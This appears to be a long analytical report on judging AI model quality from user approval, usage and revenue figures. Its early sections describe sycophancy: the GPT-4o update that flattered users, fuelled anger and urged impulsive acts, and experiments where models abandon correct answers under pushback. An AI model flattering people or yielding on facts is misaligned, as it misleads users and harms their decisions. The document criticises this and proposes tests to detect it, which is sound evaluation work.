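Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. If correcting a subtle error and adding a compliment earn the same approval, the compliment is much easier to learn. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, since the weight given to each reward also matters, but the tendency explains why a small approval signal can have a large effect.

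Who rates the answers also matters. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT users and Arena voters who ask about their own work, such as a business plan, have a stake in whether it is good, while a stranger rating the answer does not. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks the thumbs-up button. If only a small and unusual group does, training on those clicks moves the model towards that group's tastes.

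### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

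The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause. OpenAI wrote in a shorter post from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

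The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts and in its A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off but did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules, as Fortune reported, already said that the assistant should not flatter users. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users in the A/B test had liked it.

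OpenAI was wrong to treat the good A/B result as a reason to discount its expert testers' unease. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of updates make a model sycophantic. Expert testers find 60% of the sycophantic updates off and 15% of the others, so their unease has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of sycophancy. Users like being flattered, and in A/B tests they like 75% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the others, so a good result has a ratio of 1.25, also in favour of sycophancy. If the two signals are independent within each group, the testers' unease raises the probability of sycophancy from 20% to 50%, and the good A/B result raises it to 56%. On these figures, the A/B result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried.

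OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish each update's known limitations, but it did not promise to stop training on user feedback.

### Engagement as a target

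Seven months later, a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), described the same events using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had made many versions of the April update and given some users the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

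A developer that chooses which model to release partly by how often people return is optimising for return visits, even if it never uses that figure in training. In much the same way, developers who privately test many variants on Arena and release the voters' favourite are optimising for votes.

The rollback that followed users' complaints removed the most blatantly sycophantic version but left a milder one as the default. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it had improved at maths, science and coding.

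The Wall Street Journal reported that an internal shift at OpenAI towards one-click user feedback had significantly raised the number of daily users on the company's dashboards (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). According to further passages from the report, in notes by ziyunli under the same title, ChatGPT asked users to compare pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If that is right, training on preferences made the model more popular without making it much more capable. The account comes from people involved in the training, and OpenAI has not published the scores.

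User approval remained a goal. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that he also wrote "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training.

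Lambert defended OpenAI in May 2025 against the suspicion that it had set out to hook its users. He called the update a training and evaluation error, and wrote that people who shape models' behaviour at the leading companies weren't thinking about user retention. The later reporting doesn't prove him wrong about their motives, but it shows that the company considered return visits when it chose which version to release. The effect on the company's figures is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

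OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but they may also come back for flattery or out of dependence. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This shows that heavy use is not proof of benefit, but not that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may simply use it more.

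### Protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after complaints. It retired the model from the app on 13 February 2026, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. A petition to bring it back gathered more than 21,000 signatures, and OpenAI said it retired the model because only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026).

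Neither figure shows how good the model was. A petition doesn't count the people who were glad to see the model go. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, it probably understates the model's appeal, because only paying subscribers still had access and they had to switch away from the default to use it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of the protesters' posts. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, such as companionship, and 13% described relying on it for work. About 6% did both, so roughly two-thirds did neither. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

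*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational assessment of lost capability. This interpretation fits some posts better than others, since a user who had spent months fitting GPT-4o into a work routine lost something practical even if GPT-5 was more capable. Some supporters were still campaigning in October 2026 and had begun asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位. Such strong loyalty shows that some people valued the model highly, but not whether they valued its help or its agreement.

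### Experiments on agreement and approval

Experiments can separate the two by changing only how much a model agrees with people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

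The table shows how the people who got agreement differed from the people who got disagreement.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

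People gave better ratings to answers that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. They also called the agreeable model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, so many probably didn't realise it was taking their side.

These figures come from comparing a flattering model with one told to call people's behaviour "morally unacceptable", which would annoy most people. A balanced answer might have rated as well as the flattering one.

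In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans hold short conversations with three unlabelled assistants and then asked which one they would most like to continue talking to. One assistant was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, presenting several views without taking sides. All three used the same version of GPT-4o and the same instructions on tone and formatting. Most participants (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%.

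If people kept the same relative preferences when choosing between two assistants, they would pick the sycophantic one over the runner-up about 69% of the time. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 135 points, three times the gap between first and thirtieth place on its text leaderboard in late November 2026. The real effect on Arena must be much smaller, because most of its prompts don't ask for personal advice and none of its leading models is purely neutral. But the calculation shows how much a change of manner can raise a model's score when the underlying model stays the same.

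People who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say they chose the assistant that understood them best, but no more likely to say they chose the one that gave the most useful advice. A vote doesn't show which of these reasons a person had.

Ibrahim and colleagues also qualify Cheng and colleagues' finding of harm. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with neutral AI. The two teams asked different questions, but part of the earlier effect may have come from the critical model in the earlier study pushing people to apologize.

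Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and tested each version on standard benchmarks. One benchmark asked factual questions and then pushed the model repeatedly towards a wrong answer. Another presented the same conflict from each side and counted how often the model told both people they were not at fault.

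| Instructions | General knowledge | Correct after repeated pushback | Told both sides they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Be supportive and gentle | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Agree and validate | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version lower than the version with no special instructions by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. In a second experiment, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

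Participants rated the models in one kind of conversation and the researchers measured accuracy in another, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and the design can't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. For evaluators, the most useful result is that ratings did not differ significantly between the model with no special instructions and the one told to agree, although accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% to 8.7%. An A/B test that relied on those ratings could have missed the drop. General knowledge scores wouldn't have revealed it either, because they hardly changed.

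### Where flattery stops working

Approval doesn't keep rising with flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, sycophantic and effusive. 501 people rated the replies to personal conflicts, and 502 rated the replies to work conflicts. People trusted the AI most and saw it as most competent when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive, and both ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. They also usually found the mildly supportive replies warmest, except in personal relationship conflicts, where warmth ratings rose again for effusive replies.

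This is good evidence that people can recognise excessive flattery and dislike it. But the participants read about other people's conflicts, which may have made the flattery easier to notice. An AI model was told to write replies at each level of flattery, so the most flattering ones may also be cruder than anything a company would release.

The experiments are fairly consistent. Cheng and colleagues compared responses that agreed with users to responses that condemned them, and people preferred agreement. People also preferred Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant, which supported their views in the same tone as the neutral one. When Naveed and Fain made an already agreeable model more agreeable, ratings stayed about the same, and trust fell at the highest levels of agreeableness Yu and Rau tested. Training on approval would therefore tend to produce the most agreeable manner that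 users still find sincere, which is less than open flattery but can still be much more agreeable than honest advice.

The GPT-4o update went beyond that point. Within two days, users were publicly mocking ChatGPT for calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. OpenAI's tests had missed this, so users provided a better check than the company's own measurements.

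People in the A/B test probably liked the same model partly because each of them saw only their own conversations. A single compliment can seem deserved, but it looks absurd once thousands of people post the same one. The most vocal users may also have been more experienced and harder to flatter. Public complaints are therefore a good way to detect a sudden, obvious change that people can compare notes on, but a worse way to detect a gradual one, as the milder March version shows.

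### Testing for the gap

Short-term approval is a person's immediate reaction to an answer, such as a click, a vote or a rating. Later satisfaction is what they think of the answer after acting on it or learning more about the subject. The two usually agree for a shortened email, but they can differ widely for advice about a job, an illness or a marriage.

A developer that replaces thumbs-up clicks with return visits may still be rewarding sycophancy, even though return visits happen later. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the model that flattered them, and HH won on daily return as well as on preference. It would be better to ask people whether they followed the advice, whether it worked, and whether they would want the same advice again.

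Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment that an evaluator could copy. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. People with an assistant discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. After each session, the sycophantic group found the conversation more helpful and felt better than the neutral group did. But over the three weeks, the sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

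The difference in social satisfaction, which the researchers had listed in advance as an exploratory measure, is small. They found no difference in time spent with other people or in general emotional well-being. Detecting an effect of this size takes several hundred people per version, a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Nobody yet knows whether the effect grows over months.

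An outside evaluator can't randomise a company's users, but can run quicker tests on the old and new versions of a model:

- *Push back on correct answers.* Ask factual questions, then insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives way. A new version that wins more votes but gives way more often has probably gained some of its popularity by agreeing.
- *Change the user's stake.* Ask for feedback on the same essay twice, once neutrally and once after saying "I really like" it. When Naveed and Fain did this with no special instructions to the model, the second review was the kinder one in 94.7% of the cases where the two differed. A model that ignored the remark would score about 50%.
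- *Swap the sides.* Describe one conflict from both people's points of view. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is agreeing with whoever is asking.
- *Separate the rater from the asker.* Have a second person rate the answers without knowing who asked. If askers like the new version much more than outsiders do, flattery is a possible cause, though askers also know better what they needed.
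- *Ask users about flattery directly.* Yu and Rau's questionnaire has six statements, such as "The AI's praise felt performative or exaggerated". In their tests, AI models used as raters ranked the five levels in the same order as people did but gave different scores, so an evaluator who uses AI raters should check some of the ratings with people.

AI raters used the same questionnaire to score ten models for sycophancy in their replies to 20 real conflicts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three highest, averaging above 4.3 out of 7. Twenty conflicts are too few to judge a model's behaviour in general, but enough to find a large change between two versions.

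## Reading usage figures

Companies and statisticians count usage in several ways, and most of these counts can rise without any improvement in the models. Usage still looks like better evidence of quality than user ratings, because a rating takes almost no effort, while people spend their own time using a model and can leave for a rival.

### What each figure counts

A weekly user is anyone who used a product at least once in seven days. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Someone who asked for one recipe that week counts as much as someone who worked with ChatGPT every day.

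User counts over different periods aren't comparable. A monthly count includes everyone who used the product in any week of the month, so it is normally higher than a weekly one. OpenAI announced a billion monthly users in June 2026 and a billion weekly users in August. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Gemini is therefore probably further behind ChatGPT than the two latest figures suggest.

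Definitions can also shift between announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and, separately, more than 9 million paying business users. The 100 million paying users it reported in December combine the two groups, as IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) points out. If both groups are also counted in February, the total grew by about 70% rather than doubling.

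ChatGPT took about six months to grow from 900 million weekly users to a billion, then about two months to add another 200 million. During the slower period, OpenAI faced stronger competition and reached a billion later than it had expected, according to US media reports cited by CTV News. Adam Fry of OpenAI told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, that over the past year people had started using ChatGPT to look things up and to ask about money and health. New uses like these may explain part of the later jump.

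Fry also said that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI gave no source for the Google figure and did not specify a period or region. OpenAI counts each question that triggers a web search, so one conversation can be counted several times. An outside estimate from mid-2025 was about 12%, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the difference comes from growth or a different way of counting.

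Developers also report how many tokens (words or parts of words) their models read and write. Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). OpenAI's API handled 6 billion a minute in October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), and OpenAI reported more than 15 billion early in 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose only from 800 million to 900 million over roughly the same months, so OpenAI's usage grew by about 13% measured by weekly ChatGPT users and 150% measured by API tokens.

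A token count depends heavily on how much text each task involves. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models, the average model in early 2025 processed about 13 input tokens for every output token, according to figures in Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025). Software that resends a whole conversation or a large file with every request raises the count, as does a model that reasons at length before answering.

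*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one software company's monthly spending on tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, or about 20 times. The number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) rose about 1.7 times. Part of the increase in spending probably came from developers leaving another tool, Cursor, whose costs the figure omits. Even so, using token spending to measure work done would have overestimated the gain many times over.

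The US Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, on the same survey question. This figure is independent of AI developers, which is an advantage. But it counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around it, so it doesn't rise when firms already using AI use it more.

### Growth without better models

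The easiest way to raise usage is to make a product free. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so the total mostly measures the appeal of a free product. The clearest case among developers' tools is Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that xAI released in August 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that within a week it took a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens and overtook Anthropic's models as the most used for programming. xAI had subsidised the price and made deals with coding apps, including Roo Code, which offered the model free. Yet Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the best programming model at the time, kept growing at the same rate. If programmers had thought Grok was better, many of them should have left Claude.

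A company can also raise usage by switching a feature on for people who didn't ask for it. OpenAI has turned on its personal agents, called dots, by default in the ChatGPT workspaces of large companies, at no extra cost until 13 January 2027. Google is merging its AI answers and ordinary search results into one experience, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Someone who only searches for a train timetable may then count as an AI user.

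Bundling has a similar effect. In December, OpenAI added dots to the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan, after limiting them to more expensive plans and some business plans. The number of people using dots will almost certainly rise as a result, even if the agents don't change.

Apps can change a model's usage figures in the same way. In the week before 11 April 2025, two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the tokens that Fradkin recorded for the ten largest public apps on OpenRouter. If either app had changed its recommended model, OpenRouter's ranking could have changed without thousands of programmers each deciding that one model was better.

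Employers can require people to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. At the company they studied, the chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year, and most of its developers who used Claude Code started in the wave of adoption that followed. In 2026, more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily, but that share includes people whose employers expect it.

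Habit can keep usage up after a better model appears. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a code-editing test with its reasoning mode off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude remained the most popular model in both coding apps that Fradkin examined. Users may have been slow to change, or the apps may have worked better with Claude. Programmers may also have noticed a quality that the test missed, in which case their continued use of Claude was better evidence of its quality than the test score.

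Usage can also understate demand. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon grew three and a half times faster in its first week than use of Gemini 3, although Google had limited capacity to serve it.

### What happens when a new model arrives

The best evidence that usage responds to quality comes from observing people switch between models. Since outsiders can't randomise who gets a new model, Fradkin, and later Demirer and colleagues, tracked daily token counts on OpenRouter before and after major releases. The later study also uses data on business customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three of its four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models, though the OpenRouter data are public.

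When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Claude 4 Sonnet then took a large share of use from Claude 3.7. The two models cost the same, so price can't explain the second switch. Use of rival models barely changed after the Claude 3.7 release, so the figures are much stronger evidence that Anthropic had improved on its own earlier model than that it had overtaken its competitors.

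On Azure, the share of firms using each of the two most popular models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI's GPT-4o became available in May 2024. Both shares had been fairly flat until then, so the decline was probably not already under way.

Other releases took almost no usage from existing models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, gained users quickly while use of its rivals held steady. Most of the growth probably came from work that developers hadn't previously given to any model. Growth like this is evidence that a model is good value, but it is little evidence of whether the model can do harder tasks than its rivals.

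These comparisons are reliable only if nothing else affected usage at the same time. A large app could have joined OpenRouter that week, or a coding app could have moved its users to the newest Claude automatically. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Programming makes up nearly half of the tokens and roleplay about 15%, and the marketplace attracts young companies more than established ones.

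Usage can change with price even when quality stays the same. Several companies often run the same open-weight model and charge different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues compared these companies day by day, controlling for lasting differences between them, and found that a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. If that held for large cuts, a company that halved its price would process slightly more than twice as many tokens. Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a provider partly by price when users have no preference.

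When the calculation ignored differences between models, customers seemed only half as sensitive to price, at 0.55%. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides some of the effect of price. Comparing two models' token counts without allowing for price is the same mistake.

Over a longer period, usage did follow capability. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. The average price per token stayed roughly constant because customers used falling prices to move to better models rather than to pay less. But in December 2025, 90% of tokens still came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the top score was above 0.7. The average score for translation was 0.32, so a breakthrough among the top models might not visibly change what translators use.

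### Whether use means usefulness

People may use a tool heavily because they wrongly believe it helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They could use AI on randomly chosen tasks, and mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

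In one study, tasks took programmers 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Someone who believes AI saved them time would keep using it and recommend it to colleagues, so it would look successful in usage figures even though it had slowed them down.

The trial was small, and it tested early-2025 tools on code the programmers already knew very well, where AI helps least. METR reported a follow-up in February 2026. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, METR warned that selection effects had distorted the follow-up and called it "very weak evidence". For example, if programmers who benefit most from AI refuse to do half their tasks without it, an experiment will understate the benefit. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them,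 but poor evidence about whether current tools make programmers slower.

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, so the company roughly met its target ten months after announcing it. Their main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI raised output by about 46%. Two stricter methods gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

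Developers don't seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it, and developers made more new features as well as more routine changes. But each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Reversals of faulty changes stayed rare. He and colleagues say that none of their checks shows what the extra code was worth.

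The researchers also looked for jumps in the company's output after Anthropic released new models. When they repeated the test with an invented release date in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those for the real dates. Output grew along with the company's use of AI, but the data don't show whether better models caused any of the growth.

The benefit of AI coding tools shrinks between writing code and delivering software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised code changes by 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps reached the four app marketplaces in the study, but total app use didn't rise.

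Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the shrinkage to the parts of the job that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. A standard formula for output shows what such a low value implies. Let $A$ be the coding that AI speeds up and $H$ the human work around it, such as deciding what to build and testing it, and give them equal weight:

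$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1 and $A$ rises by 180% to 2.8, output $Y$ rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise $Y$ by no more than 26% if $H$ stays at 1. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how AI can get much better at coding, and be used far more, with little effect on finished products.

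Studies of whole populations find similar gaps between AI use and its measured effects. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised programmers' online code contributions by 3.6%. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

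Profit may take longer to respond. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months, so a survey of recent adopters would miss most of the gain. Competition can also force firms to pass savings on to customers, so AI can be useful without raising profits. Unchanged profits are therefore weak evidence that AI is useless, but they mean that rising adoption can't substitute for a measured benefit.

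### The usage figures that carry most information

Total users and total tokens are the weakest evidence of capability, because price, defaults and the amount of text per task all affect them. They are better evidence of how many people a model reaches, which matters for questions such as how much harm a fault could do.

The most informative figure is the share of paying customers who move from a company's old model to its new one while both are available at the same price. These customers can compare the two models on their own work, and they lose nothing by staying with the old one. The figure is better still if it counts only customers who choose the model themselves, because some apps switch their users automatically. Outsiders can approximate it from OpenRouter's daily counts in the weeks after a release. Claude 3.7 kept a substantial share of its use after Claude 4 arrived, which suggests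 that some people found the newer model worse for their work or not worth the trouble of switching.

Use that continues after a subsidy ends is also strong evidence that a product is useful, since people then have to decide whether it is worth its price. The number of companies using dots in December 2026 is weak evidence, because OpenAI had switched them on at no extra charge. Continued use in the spring, once dots cost money, will be much harder to explain unless companies benefit from them.

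## Reading revenue figures

People who pay for a model have more reason to judge it carefully than people who use it for free. A business that buys access to Claude sees how the model handles its own work and can stop paying the next month if the results disappoint. Repeated payment is better evidence than a single vote, because a buyer who misjudged the model at first has had time to correct the mistake.

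Anthropic's revenue figures show how strong this evidence can be. In October 2026 the company published its accounts to sell shares to the public. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that for every $100 customers had spent with Anthropic a year earlier, they were now spending about $900, even after counting those who had cut back or left. About 250 customers had each paid at least $10 million over twelve months, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026). Few companies would spend that much on an experiment, or on an assistant that only flattered their staff.

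Spending has probably grown faster than usefulness, since token spending grew far faster than output at the software company that He and colleagues studied. But Anthropic's customers had a year to find out whether Claude helped them, and as a group they bought much more of it.

### Turning revenue into a capability score

Stanford University's Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the speed at which AI companies have reached large revenues as a sign of how far the technology has come. That is mostly a claim about adoption. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses revenue as evidence of capability itself. In August 2026 it fitted a curve relating the leading developer's annual revenue to the ECI, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. Read in the other direction, the relation gives an implied gain in capability:

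$$\Delta\text{ECI} = 15\,\log_{10}\frac{R_{\text{end}}}{R_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{start}}$ and $R_{\text{end}}$ are annual revenue at the start and end of a period. Doubling revenue implies a gain of about 4.5 points, and a 17% rise implies one point.

The forecasters use this curve to estimate when AI will reach a milestone they call Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They guess how much revenue a company would have at that point and extend the curve to that amount. Two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and how long a task AI can complete, gave similar dates, which made one of the forecasters somewhat more confident.

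The three methods aren't independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is less reassuring. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters assumed a current rate of five to seven times a year because they expected growth to slow. They acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They also list factors not included in the curve, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit on each sale.

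### What a run rate measures

Most revenue figures in the news are run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned almost nothing before that. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes.

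Multiplying recent revenue to get a run rate magnifies unusual months. In May, Willison (2026) relayed an Axios story in which an AI consultant claimed that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. If all of that fell within 28 days, Anthropic's formula would turn it into $6.5 billion of run rate, compared with $47 billion for the whole company in late May. The story is second-hand and anonymous, but the same arithmetic would apply to any large customer that overspent and then set a limit.

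Usage-based revenue can also disappear quickly. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the company's income repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that large customers could reduce their spending. This risk to investors is partly an advantage for anyone using revenue as a check on quality, because customers without long contracts can respond sooner when a model disappoints them.

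A run rate is usually unaudited, and sometimes the company hasn't announced it. On 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure that was about $20 billion too high. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $50 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) relays reports that the higher number came from one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate grew 70% between June and September.

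The investor may have applied the 70% to the wrong starting point. Growth of 70% to $50 billion implies about $29 billion in June, but newspapers had reported more than $40 billion in August. That figure still included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion.

Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. If a cloud provider sells $100 of Claude usage and keeps $20 (invented figures), Anthropic could report the gross $100 or the net $80. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that gross counting makes Anthropic look larger than rivals that report net.

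### What the filed accounts add

The most reliable figures since October come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Auditors must check the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the most recent quarters. The company is legally liable for serious errors, but the regulator does not confirm that the figures are accurate.

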